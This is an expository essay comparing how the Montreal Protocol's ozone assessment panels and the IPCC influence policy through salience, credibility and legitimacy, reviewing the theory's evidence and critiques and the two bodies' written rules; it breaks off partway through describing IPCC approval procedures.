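# Salience, credibility and legitimacy in the ozone panels and the IPCC, with lessons for AI

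## The ozone panels and the IPCC

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Three standing expert panels advise its parties, the governments that have joined the treaty and jointly decide its rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, reviews climate change research for governments. The ozone panels and the IPCC both rely on scientists who volunteer their time, and have been producing reports for more than three decades.

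Governments have used the two sets of reports differently. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have changed its control schedules at seven of their meetings, listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, mostly to tighten the limits after reading their panels' findings. IPCC reports have shaped the climate debate among governments, companies and the public, but they have seldom settled a specific treaty decision, such as how far emissions must fall and by what date. In *Mobilization, diffusion and use of scientific expertise* (2004), Watson, a former chair of the IPCC, and Gitay reviewed the large environmental assessments and described a general lack of policies based on their findings, with ozone the one exception.

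The contrast is easy to overstate, since the same paper calls the IPCC "highly influential". It credits the IPCC's first report with providing the scientific and technical basis for the UN climate convention, and the second with doing the same for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emission targets for industrialized countries. Still, ozone reports led much more directly to particular rules. Why they did is now a practical question for AI, because the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025.

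### What an assessment is

Reports of this kind are called assessments. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to be useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. Because the knowledge must be made public, a scientist's private advice to a minister is not an assessment. The experts may do new research or only weigh what others have published, and the decision makers may be companies, laboratories and campaign groups as well as governments.

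In a 2007 study of eight assessment processes, including the ozone panels and the IPCC, the US National Academies added that experts do this work in response to users' information needs. By that definition, a literature review that nobody asked for and that bears on no decision is not an assessment. Both sources describe an assessment more as a process than as a document. Scientists and officials argue, explain and learn from one another for years before a report appears, and some assessments never produce one.

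### The Montreal Protocol and its adjustments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, insulating foams and solvents. Halons, a related group that contains bromine, were used in fire extinguishers. According to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, from the US oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA, CFCs are inert in the lower atmosphere, so they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they break apart and release their chlorine. Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, which shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. More ultraviolet radiation at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts and damages ecosystems. NOAA also describes a scenario without the Montreal Protocol in which emissions grow by 3 per cent a year and the amount of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere reaches nearly ten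 times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s.

In 1985, 26 nations signed the Vienna Convention, a framework that committed them to do research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" but set no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, set limits and entered into force in 1989. It now has 198 parties and, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol*, covers nearly 100 chemicals. It caps each country's production and consumption of each group of chemicals, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Developed countries cut first, and developing countries follow on a later timetable with money from a Multilateral Fund that the parties set up in 1991.

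The parties can change these caps without negotiating a new treaty. Under paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, they may decide on further cuts, or on different timing, "based on the assessments" that the protocol requires. The procedure runs as follows:

- The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
- The parties try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, they may vote, and the proposal passes with two-thirds of those voting, provided that it also has a majority among developing countries and a majority among developed ones.
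- The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

Under the treaty, such a decision is called an adjustment. It applies only to chemicals the treaty already controls. To add new ones, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. They last did this in Kigali in 2016, adding 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that warm the climate but do not deplete ozone.

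The parties used this power to tighten the limits on CFCs. The 1987 text required a 50 per cent cut by 1998. In London in 1990 the parties moved that cut forward to 1995, added a ceiling of 15 per cent of the 1986 level from 1997, and set a limit of zero from 2000. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) also contains a promise to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. In Copenhagen that year the parties brought the CFC phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996. In 2007 they moved the end of nearly all production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful chemicals that industry had adopted as a stopgap, forward by about a decade.

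Without these later decisions, the ozone layer would have kept deteriorating. According to NOAA, the limits of 1987 and 1990 would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The Copenhagen limits of 1992 were the first projected to reduce their levels.

Adjustments can also loosen the rules. In 2018 the parties extended the permitted uses of HCFCs in developed countries after 2020 to include, among other uses, solvents for making rocket engines and the servicing of existing fire-suppression equipment. Their decision noted a report in which the technology panel had found a continuing need for the chemicals in fire protection and some other niche applications. This small case shows the parties drawing on panel advice that favoured looser rules.

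### The three ozone panels

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Governments agreed on four panels in 1988, and the first meeting of the parties endorsed them in 1989. The technical and economic panels merged in 1990, leaving the three that the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* describes. The Scientific Assessment Panel assesses the state of the ozone layer and the related atmospheric science, including the links between ozone and climate. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel assesses how ozone loss affects human health and the environment. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (the "technology panel") assesses what could replace the controlled chemicals and gathers figures on how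 much of them the world still makes, uses and emits.

In 2026, the technology panel has 19 members and the environmental effects panel has 32, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). The science panel draws on hundreds of researchers, 66 of whom attend its review meeting. Five committees, each with 14 to 38 members, do much of the technology panel's detailed work. They cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, the pesticide methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses.

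Since 1991 the three panels have completed nine of their large four-yearly assessments, and they are due to finish the tenth at the end of 2026. They also send the parties short progress reports each year. In addition, the technology panel writes reports on request, each answering a specific question that the parties have put in a formal decision. The parties have asked, for example, how much money the Multilateral Fund needs, how to destroy old stocks of chemicals, and whether a country's request for an exemption is technically justified. Their questions for 2026 include whether inhalers could run on propellants that warm the climate less. Panel members attend the negotiations too. At a working-group meeting in July 2025, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the technology panel's experts supported delegates as they negotiated draft decisions.

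### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, trace its founding partly to dissatisfaction with a small, poorly funded advisory group that the same two agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions had set up in 1986. They also cite a wish among governments, including several US departments, to monitor science with such large consequences. The panel's members are governments, currently 195 of them. They meet at least once a year, decide what the reports will cover and approve the results. Thousands of scientists write the reports in each round.

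The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change. Working Group II covers its impacts on societies and ecosystems, and how people might adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit emissions. Each group writes its own volume, and together they produce a shorter synthesis. A full set takes about six years. In between, the IPCC publishes special reports on narrower subjects, such as extreme weather or the effects of 1.5°C of warming. It has completed six full assessments and began its seventh in July 2023.

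For its first two years the IPCC also debated what governments should do. Several developing countries objected. Western researchers dominated climate science, and these governments feared that a body that both judged the science and discussed the response would let the West dictate climate policy. In 1990 a separate negotiating committee took over drafting what became the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and the IPCC went back to assessment. It has since aimed to be policy-neutral, informing policy choices without favouring one of them. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), its reports may discuss what a given response would imply, but "do not tell policymakers what actions to take".

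The IPCC therefore stands outside the treaty that uses its work most. In *Cooperation with the IPCC*, the UNFCCC secretariat describes the panel as an independent body with which the secretariat is to cooperate closely, and from which the convention's committee on scientific advice seeks information. The panel's reports do reach the negotiators. The sixth assessment, for instance, informed the outcome of the first global stocktake, the review of collective progress that governments carry out under the Paris Agreement of 2015. It is hard to tell from the word "informed", though, which sentence of the outcome would have read differently without the assessment.

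### What counts as influence

Clark and colleagues at first counted an assessment as influential only if it led governments or others to adopt policies or behaviour that they would not have adopted otherwise. This test missed much of what they wanted to study, because effects on global environmental problems are often indirect and can take years to show. They therefore widened the definition to include changes in who takes part in an issue, what those people want or believe, how they describe the problem, or whether it is on the agenda.

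The choice between the two tests matters more for judging the IPCC than for judging the ozone panels. Pearce and Mahony credit the IPCC with helping to firmly establish climate change on international policy agendas, which is considerable influence in the broad sense. They also note that global emissions have kept rising since 1988. That is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because emissions might have risen faster without the reports, and nobody can observe whether they would have.

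The same difficulty applies to the apparent successes. The parties opened their 1990 London decision by stating that they were acting "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". This wording doesn't prove that the panels' findings moved them, because the protocol allows adjustments only on that basis. Delegates who had decided for commercial or domestic reasons would have had to write much the same sentence. Timing doesn't settle the matter either. NOAA notes that the parties strengthened the protocol as the science became more certain and as substitutes came onto the market, so a decision that followed a report often followed a change in industry as well.

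An assessment can gain influence without changing. In the volume that Clark and colleagues introduce, Stacy VanDeveer studied reports on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe and attributed their rising influence largely to the region's changing politics, and hardly to anything in the reports. Experts may also change officials' minds in conversation long before a report is published, and the report then gets the credit. The National Academies concluded that it is "virtually impossible" to separate an assessment's effect on decision makers from the effects of economic analysis and of social and political pressure. Like many scholars in the field, they instead considered whether an assessment's intended users find it relevant, technically sound and fairly produced, which is easier to observe.

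No single source of evidence solves this problem, but several can reduce it. The written rules of the ozone panels and the IPCC set out who chooses the questions and who approves the answers. Histories of particular negotiations can show whether a report arrived before governments had settled their positions, and whether the text they agreed on followed it. Scholars have also compared larger numbers of environmental treaties and their advisers, partly to find out whether the successes are due to good panels or easier problems. The ozone treaty allows comparisons between chemicals, since the same panels have advised the same parties on many of them, not always with the same result. For AI, the only evidence so far is the short record of existing international bodies, including the new UN panel.

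## The theory of salience, credibility and legitimacy

The National Academies looked for three qualities that scholars call salience, credibility and legitimacy. Earlier writers had discussed each of them, but the Global Environmental Assessment project, a research programme based at Harvard University, combined them into a single theory of why some assessments influence decisions and others do not. The project began in the mid-1990s, and by 2001 its members had examined more than 12 assessment processes, on subjects including climate change, ozone depletion and biodiversity.

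Clark and colleagues, whose book presents the project's later results, first expected influence to depend mostly on what a report contained and how closely its producers worked with its users. They were especially interested in credibility. Members of the project could easily name failed assessments but struggled to define a successful one. *Designing effective assessments* (Eckley, 2001) explains that they therefore asked why particular assessments had failed, and the reasons fell into three groups. Some users had doubted the science (credibility), some had found it irrelevant to their decisions (salience), and some believed that the process had ignored their interests (legitimacy).

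### Building the theory step by step

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces the theory with a simple story about scientists and decision makers. As an invented example, suppose an official must decide what year to ban a solvent, and one chemist advises them.

Information has salience when it bears on a choice that the user faces. A chemist studying a solvent may be most curious about how it behaves in the upper atmosphere, while an official needs to know whether factories could switch to something else by a given date. Unless they talk, the chemist will probably answer the wrong question. Information can also lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, or because its scope is too broad or too narrow. Farmers deciding when to plant, for example, need to know when the rains will come as well as how much rain to expect.

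Credibility is the user's belief that information meets scientific and technical standards. If two chemists give an official conflicting answers to the same question, both answers are relevant, and the official will probably follow the chemist who seems more believable. Few officials can check the chemistry themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part, which organization issued the findings, and whether the process seemed to let interests determine the result. Credibility can also grow or shrink over time, as users compare predictions with what happened.

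Finally, an official from another country, where replacing the solvent would cost more, may accept that the advice is relevant and technically sound, but object that the chemists never considered those costs and that nobody from the country helped choose the questions. Legitimacy is the user's belief that the process was unbiased and fair, and that it considered different people's values, concerns and circumstances. According to Cash and colleagues, information that lacks legitimacy will probably go unused, however relevant and sound it is.

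### Judgments and thresholds

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgments that particular people make, so the same report can be credible to some users and not to others. Cash and colleagues give an example from the High Plains Aquifer, a body of underground water beneath much of the US Great Plains. State officials may trust a study by the state geological survey because the survey employs the state's best geologists and submits its work to peer review. Local landowners may distrust the same study because they think the geologists do not understand conditions on their land. However, people are more likely to find information salient, credible or legitimate when others already do.

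Cash and colleagues propose that each attribute has a threshold. If users judge that a report falls below any one of the three, they will probably ignore it, even if they rate it highly on the other two. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention, for instance, largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it did not address the questions that interested them. Clark and colleagues call clearing all three thresholds "necessary, but not sufficient" for a report to have an effect, because decision makers who have firmly settled on their goals and methods tend to ignore new information of any kind.

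The thresholds differ from one issue to another. Eckley compares climate change with European air pollution, which governments had been addressing regularly for more than 20 years. In the air pollution talks, negotiators trusted scientists who represented governments and often worked for regulatory agencies. Eckley doubts that this arrangement would have been credible in the climate talks, where far more was in dispute. The most important attribute can also change during a single assessment. The US National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups of stakeholders helping to decide what it should cover, which was meant to increase its salience and legitimacy. A more select group of experts then did the analysis, which was meant to increase its credibility.

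Cash and colleagues claim that thresholds exist but do not say how high they are, so it is hard to tell in advance whether an assessment has met them.

### Trade-offs and complementarities

Steps that raise one attribute often affect the others. In Switzerland's official climate scenarios of 2018, for example, salience conflicted with credibility. The Swiss scientists started from European simulations with a 12-kilometre resolution, which was too coarse for local planning, so they refined the results to a 2-kilometre grid. They also converted some results into measures that users wanted, such as heat stress and drought. In *From regional climate models to usable information*, Jebeile (2024) argues that such steps make projections more relevant to users but also add uncertainty.

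Attention to users' needs made forecasts in the Pacific more credible. A centre founded in 1994 forecasts the effects of El Niño for Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall across the region. Local managers explain what they need to know and supply data on rainfall and streams. Cash and colleagues report that, as a result, the forecasts are specific enough to use, covering a particular stream or one side of an island. The managers also find the forecasts believable, partly because they recognize the places and events described.

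Making a report more salient to one user can make it less legitimate to another. When the European Environment Agency prepared a large report on Europe's environment in 1999, it worked mainly with the European Commission and less with the EU's member states. According to Eckley, this made the report salient to the Commission but had unforeseen effects on how the member states received it. In south-west Nebraska, however, involving users helped with both salience and legitimacy. Farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the aquifer, such as what would happen if the local water district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. The answers were therefore relevant to them, and they had reason to regard the process as fair.

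Credibility and legitimacy conflicted in plant breeding. Breeders had traditionally kept farmers out of their research because they feared they could not otherwise standardize their trials. This protected the work's scientific credibility, but farmers did not see the process as legitimate. It also made the research less salient, because the new crops often lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as good taste and easy storage. In Canada's Atlantic fisheries, credibility and legitimacy seem to have risen together. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, inshore fishermen regarded the official estimates of fish stocks as politicized. The government later made the process more transparent and let more people take part. Preliminary interviews cited by Cash and colleagues suggested that the estimates became both more legitimate and more credible.

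Some kinds of participation require far more resources than others. In several cases that Eckley reviewed, people accepted a process as legitimate once they had nominal representation. The IPCC gained legitimacy in developing countries by including their scientists as co-authors of every chapter, even though some of them did little to shape the text. But an assessment became salient only when people took a substantial part in the work, which required training, time and administrative support as well as travel money.

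These examples show that side effects occur, but their direction is hard to predict. Cash and colleagues consider how attempts to raise each attribute affect the other two, and for all six combinations they list a way the other attribute can rise and a way it can fall. Scholars also disagree about which conflicts are avoidable. Jebeile argues that, for regional climate projections, scientists can maximize legitimacy without losing any credibility, but cannot escape the trade-off between credibility and salience.

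### The evidence behind the theory

Cash and colleagues drew on a review of earlier research and on workshops with scientists, officials and other practitioners in several parts of the world. They also compared cases from water management on the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, farm research and North Atlantic fisheries.

One of the clearest comparisons in the water cases is between south-west Nebraska and Texas. In south-west Nebraska, the manager of the water district and a county adviser who connects farmers with the state university have, since the 1970s, brought farmers, university researchers, federal scientists and state officials together to build models of the aquifer. In Texas, several water districts had concluded by the late 1990s that they needed to limit pumping, but they had no close links to the scientists. They therefore lacked the information to persuade local people that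 limits were worthwhile, or to work out which limits would be most effective. The El Niño cases are similar. Southern Africa had no organization like the Pacific centre, and farmers there often received forecasts late and did not know how to interpret them.

Cash and colleagues concluded from these contrasts that it helps to have a "boundary organization", which works between scientists and decision makers and answers to both. Such an organization translates technical language and passes users' questions to researchers. It also keeps users and politicians away from the parts of the work that scientists should control, such as peer review. The European Environment Agency sees itself as playing much the same role, though participants at the workshop Eckley reported on disagreed about whether it met the definition.

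The cases are good reasons to take the theory seriously but weak evidence of how much each attribute matters. Southern Africa and the Pacific islands differ in many ways besides whether they have a forecasting centre. The plant breeders were still experimenting with ways to involve farmers, and Cash and colleagues left the effects for future research. A process can also win people's trust without solving the problem it addresses. In fisheries, Cash and colleagues noted little sign that overfishing had diminished significantly in most coastal waters after two decades of scientific management.

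None of the four fields involves the ozone layer, so the ozone treaty is a useful test of the theory, though not an entirely independent one. Cash and colleagues built on more than a decade of research by their group and its collaborators, some of it on ozone depletion. Eckley also used ozone reports to illustrate the theory. Scientists from the United States and Britain did most of the work on the early reports, but governments elsewhere accepted them as legitimate because they appeared under the authority of the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. If the theory fits the ozone panels, that is weaker evidence for it than if its creators had never studied them.

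### Are these the right three attributes?

In 2015 Heink and colleagues criticized the three concepts as vague and overlapping. Cash and colleagues' definitions do overlap. Users are supposed to judge credibility partly by who took part and whether interests influenced the result, and legitimacy on much the same grounds.

Credibility and legitimacy can be hard to separate, as the Canadian cod fishery shows. Before the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, government scientists estimated the stock partly from the catches of the offshore fleet. They had no comparable way to include the observations of inshore fishermen, whose catches were falling. These fishermen could complain that the process was unfair, or that the estimates were wrong because they left out important evidence. Cash and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem of legitimacy, but it was also a problem of credibility.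 The same difficulty arises with the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, which includes experts from industry. A government that suspects them of bias might call the panel's advice illegitimate, unreliable or both.

Dunn and Laing (2017) challenged the theory more directly in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, arguing that the three attributes reflect what scientists care about more than what policymakers need. In more than seventy interviews about urban water, they found the three to be a "poor predictor" of policymakers' concerns. They proposed four others: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Dunn and Laing acknowledge that their list in effect counts relevance twice, and Cash and colleagues had already included timing and scope in their definition of salience. Both sides therefore agree that relevance matters but disagree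 about credibility and legitimacy, which were much lower priorities for the policymakers interviewed.

Replying later that year in *What use is CRELE?*, Tangney (2017) conceded that the original framework is flawed and its terms ambiguous, but maintained that Dunn and Laing had fallen into some of the same ambiguities. Tangney also argued that interview evidence alone should not decide whether a framework is worth using, and that the older framework at least "does point to appropriate priorities" for public decisions. This is partly an argument about how officials ought to use evidence. Officials who care mostly about convenient and timely advice might be making a mistake, and a framework that followed their preferences would repeat it. But that argument does not support the original claim, which was about what makes information influential in practice.

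The idea of thresholds suggests another possible defence. Policymakers may seldom mention credibility because nearly all the research that reaches them is credible enough. Someone choosing between two safe cars might talk only about price, but would still refuse to buy a dangerous one. If so, interviews about what policymakers want will understate the importance of attributes they take for granted. Urban water may also be less contentious than a global treaty, so that people who use research on it need less reassurance about fairness. This defence is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because the theory can then explain policymakers' indifference to credibility as easily as their concern for it.

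### Prediction and hindsight

The theory is easy to apply once the outcome is known. If governments ignored a report, a scholar can usually find someone who thought it irrelevant, weak or unfair, and conclude that it fell below a threshold. If governments acted on it, the scholar can conclude that it cleared all three thresholds. Even a report that seems to have cleared all three and was still ignored doesn't contradict the theory, because clearing them is not supposed to guarantee action. People may also come to regard an assessment as credible because governments have acted on it, rather than the other way around.

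Many scholars use the theory in this retrospective way. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations*, for example, applies it to regional centres that supply satellite data for managing water. The paper attributes the centres' legitimacy to their location in respected local institutions, their credibility to the involvement of leading scientists, and their salience to users' role in designing services. This is a reasonable description of a successful programme, but it does not show that a similar programme without one of these features would have failed.

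The theory's creators have been fairly cautious about its power to predict. Clark and colleagues aimed to explore propositions "rather than test hypotheses", and hoped that later scholars would do the testing. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 journal article on the framework, claimed only that efforts are "more likely to be effective" if they strengthen all three attributes together. Cash returned to the subject with Belloy in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020), which reported that "tentative explorations" suggested the model was still useful. Other scholars have put the claim more strongly. *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce's report for the British Academy, states that the perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy of evidence "determine whether it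 is used".

A few researchers have tried to test parts of the theory. McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, studied 14 temporary trials of new policies in the Netherlands, all relevant to adapting to climate change. They set out in advance how the design of a trial should affect decision makers' opinions of it:

- Trials that experts ran at a distance from policymakers should seem highly credible and moderately legitimate, but not salient.
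- Trials that were open to many groups and kinds of knowledge should seem highly legitimate, and moderately credible and salient.
- Trials that policymakers organized to promote a solution they had already chosen should seem highly salient, but not very credible or legitimate.

They then surveyed more than 70 people. In general, the trials had a medium to high influence on decision makers' opinions, and design had a noticeable effect. The results support the idea that organizers can influence the three attributes through design. But McFadgen and Huitema used the attributes as their measure of influence, partly because effects on decisions are hard to demonstrate, so the results do not show that the attributes change decisions.

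Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts examined how salience, credibility and legitimacy relate to decisions, not just opinions. They studied projects that used the same software to estimate the benefits people receive from nature, such as clean water, and to inform planning. According to an account from the University of Vermont, where two of the three worked, they surveyed decision makers and had experts review 15 cases with different levels of policy impact. Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than credibility or salience was. This is some of the best evidence that at least one of the attributes matters for decisions, and it conflicts with the low priority that Dunn and Laing's interviewees gave to legitimacy. It should not settle the question, however, because 15 cases is a small number and people who know that a project succeeded may remember its process as fairer than it seemed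 at the time. Since all the projects used the same software, they may also have differed too little in technical quality to reveal an effect of credibility.

The theory is therefore more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than for forecasting which reports will succeed. A stronger test would use evidence of what users thought before they made their decision, such as their statements during negotiations. It would also look for cases that could prove the theory wrong. The idea of thresholds would be much weaker if an assessment changed a treaty even though the governments concerned thought it irrelevant, unsound or unfair. Written rules can also serve as evidence, because they are in place before anyone knows what a report will achieve.

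## What the written rules show

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the founding text of the ozone panels, is only three sentences long. It requires regular reviews, lets the parties decide who sits on the panels and what the panels must do, and gives the panels a year to report. The technology panel also works under detailed terms of reference, which the parties rewrote in 2012 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*.

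The IPCC's member governments wrote its rules themselves. The IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013) define its role in two pages, and the IPCC's *Appendix A* (2013) adds more than twenty on how to prepare, review and approve a report. The main differences between the technology panel's rules of 2012 and the IPCC's of 2013 are as follows:

| | Technology panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The parties, in the treaty and in formal decisions | Member governments, who agree on each report's scope and outline after experts have drafted it |
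| Who picks the authors? | The parties appoint the panel; the heads of its committees appoint committee members | The elected bureau of each working group, largely from lists that governments and observer organizations supply |
| What evidence may they use? | The terms of reference set no limits | Peer-reviewed research first, then other reports whose quality the authors have checked; no blogs, broadcasts or personal communications |
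| Who reviews the drafts? | Members, and anyone else they choose to show a draft | Outside experts, then experts and governments together |
| Who approves the summary? | The experts themselves, by consensus | Governments, line by line, in consultation with the authors |
| How often do reports come? | Every four years, every year and on request | On a schedule that governments set for each report, with a full set about every six years |
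| Who receives them? | The parties, through the treaty's secretariat | The IPCC's own member governments, and then the public |

### Setting the question

The ozone panels' standing task is broad, since Article 6 covers every control measure in the treaty, but the parties have narrowed it over time. In 1992, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13*, they asked the technology panel to report every year on technical progress in reducing the use and emissions of controlled chemicals. They can also drop work they no longer need. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they reduced reporting by the committees on foams and methyl bromide to once every two years.

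The requested reports are narrower still, and can be tied to a single decision at a particular meeting. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025), the parties asked the technology panel for a report that would enable their next meeting "to adopt a decision on the appropriate level" of funding for the Multilateral Fund in 2027–2029.

The parties also gave the panel detailed instructions for estimating the funding requirement. The panel had to work out what countries would need to comply with the treaty, independently of the fund's own business plan, using a range of cost figures from past projects. It had to prepare separate scenarios for countries that might volunteer to phase down HFCs ahead of schedule, so that their costs could be seen apart from the main estimate. It also had to give rough figures for the two following three-year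 periods and publish its calculations in an appendix. The parties wanted all this two months before a working-group meeting in July 2026. At that meeting the panel presented TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), which first restated the parties' request and then estimated the cost of each group of chemicals.

The other requests from the same meeting were nearly as specific. The parties asked why reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, differ from those scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. They also asked how much unwanted refrigerant exists worldwide, which facilities could accept it from abroad, and how much halon will still be needed to put out fires on aircraft.

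An IPCC report begins with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organizations and members of the IPCC's elected bureaus nominate people to attend, and the bureaus select them. The participants draft an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and what it will cover. The outline mainly lists topics rather than posing a question, but governments still fight over it. According to *Governmental Approval*, some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", either because they were oil producers who wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change or because of unresolved conflicts in the climate talks. The approved outline nevertheless leaves authors a lot of freedom in how they treat each topic.

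The IPCC has a procedure for answering questions from climate negotiators. The parties to the UN climate convention can formally request a "technical paper", and the IPCC's bureau decides whether to agree. However, a technical paper may only use material already in IPCC reports, including the studies and models on which those reports relied, so negotiators cannot use one to find out what has changed since the last report. The paper must also open with a statement that the IPCC's governments have not considered it for acceptance or approval. A special report can cover newer research, but must go through the same scoping, review and approval as a full assessment.

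The ozone panels and the IPCC therefore differ in salience partly because of how they were designed. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can ask their experts a question one year and have an answer in time for a decision the next. The IPCC's member governments commission reports that must serve many users for years, and a separate body makes the treaty decisions.

### Choosing authors and evidence

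Governments have more control over who sits on the technology panel than over who writes an IPCC chapter. A party nominates each member of the panel, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half the members should come from developing countries. The heads of the panel's committees choose the committees' members after consulting the governments concerned. IPCC governments also nominate candidates, but the bureau of each working group makes the selection and may add experts no government nominated. The bureau has to aim for a range of views, a balance of men and women, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and normally at least two authors from developing countries.

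The parties gained more control over appointments to the technology panel in 2012. Under its earlier terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, the panel could propose new members itself and needed only to consult their governments. Since 2012, only parties have been able to nominate members. Five years before the change, the National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments* reported that the panel's long success had provoked a backlash from people "seeking to reimpose political control". The new rule is consistent with that account, though the parties gave a milder reason in their decision, that they wanted to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

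Once appointed, members of the technology panel serve as individuals. They may not be current representatives of a party, and they do not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Each year they must disclose any jobs, shares, patents and research grants that bear on the panel's work, as well as who pays for their participation. A member may withhold commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions of related topics. Under the rules, a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, and the parties expect the panel to include people with different perspectives and affiliations.

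The two bodies differ most on evidence. IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may use reports from governments, companies and other organizations if they check the quality of each one, and reviewers must be able to obtain any source that is not publicly available. A scientist's unpublished remark to an author is not an acceptable source. The technology panel has no such rules, and in the request about the Multilateral Fund the parties told it to "consult widely" and to use any source it found useful.

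Each arrangement suits its subject. Anyone who doubts an IPCC finding can look up the studies behind it, which helps its credibility with people who do not know the authors. But an engineer who gets a new solvent to work in a factory may not publish the result for years, if ever. A panel that had to wait for a journal article would often tell governments that a substitute was unavailable when a company was already using it. Relying on unpublished results does mean that outsiders have to take more on trust. The National Academies, in *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, also point out that technology assessments can involve companies' confidential information and may give some participants an advantage over their competitors.

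### Peer review and mutual checking

An IPCC draft goes through two rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments comment on the second for at least as long. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who must not have written it. They make sure the authors give every substantial comment proper consideration and that the text reflects genuine controversies. After governments accept the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

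The technology panel's early organizers chose a very different method. They needed engineers from the companies that used CFCs, because those engineers knew what could replace the chemicals. According to the National Academies, the organizers set up confidential working groups of experts from firms with similar problems, such as how to make insulating foam without CFCs. The organizers trusted the participants, who had overlapping expertise and a balance of commercial interests, to "police each other for self-serving claims", and no outside reviewers checked the results.

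For example, if an engineer from a foam manufacturer claimed that no substitute for CFCs would be ready for ten years, an academic reviewer might find this hard to dispute, because the relevant tests are private. A supplier of a substitute would know about the tests and have a commercial reason to mention them. If the supplier exaggerated in turn, the foam manufacturers in the room would know how its product had performed in their own factories. A claim that survives this kind of argument is fairly likely to be true, even though nobody involved is neutral.

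The groups almost always reached a consensus by arguing from evidence, and when they did not, they included dissenting text in their reports. The National Academies studied eight assessment processes and considered the technology panel the one conspicuous success at making an assessment relevant, credible and legitimate by involving experts from the affected firms. Their study covers practice only up to 2007, and they did not check how many of the panel's individual findings proved correct.

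Mutual checking works only if at least one participant stands to lose from a false claim. If every firm in an industry wants more time, their engineers could all say that a phase-out is harder than it is, and no one would contradict them. The National Academies observed that the interests of the main industrial participants had gradually diverged from the questions governments still needed to answer, and that it had become harder to attract enough experts. Peer review does not depend on commercial rivalry, but reviewers may lack the information to spot a misleading claim, and they have less reason to look for one.

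Outsiders can also learn less from mutual checking. The 2012 rules bar observers from the technology panel's meetings and restrict access to drafts. The panel may show a draft to other people but does not have to seek outside review. The public may comment on the committees' reports, and the committee heads must reply.

The ozone treaty's science panel has relied on peer review throughout, including expert review of its latest report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The treaty's success therefore does not show that peer review is unnecessary. The parties receive peer-reviewed findings about the atmosphere and mutually checked findings about industry.

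### Acceptance, adoption and approval

IPCC governments endorse different texts in different ways, for which the IPCC has three terms:

- **Acceptance** applies to the full report, which can run to thousands of pages. Governments agree that it gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" without discussing it line by line.
- **Adoption** applies mainly to the longer part of the synthesis report, which the rules limit to 30–50 pages. Governments endorse it section by section, roughly a page at a time.
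- **Approval** applies to the summaries for policymakers. Governments discuss each line in detail and agree on it.

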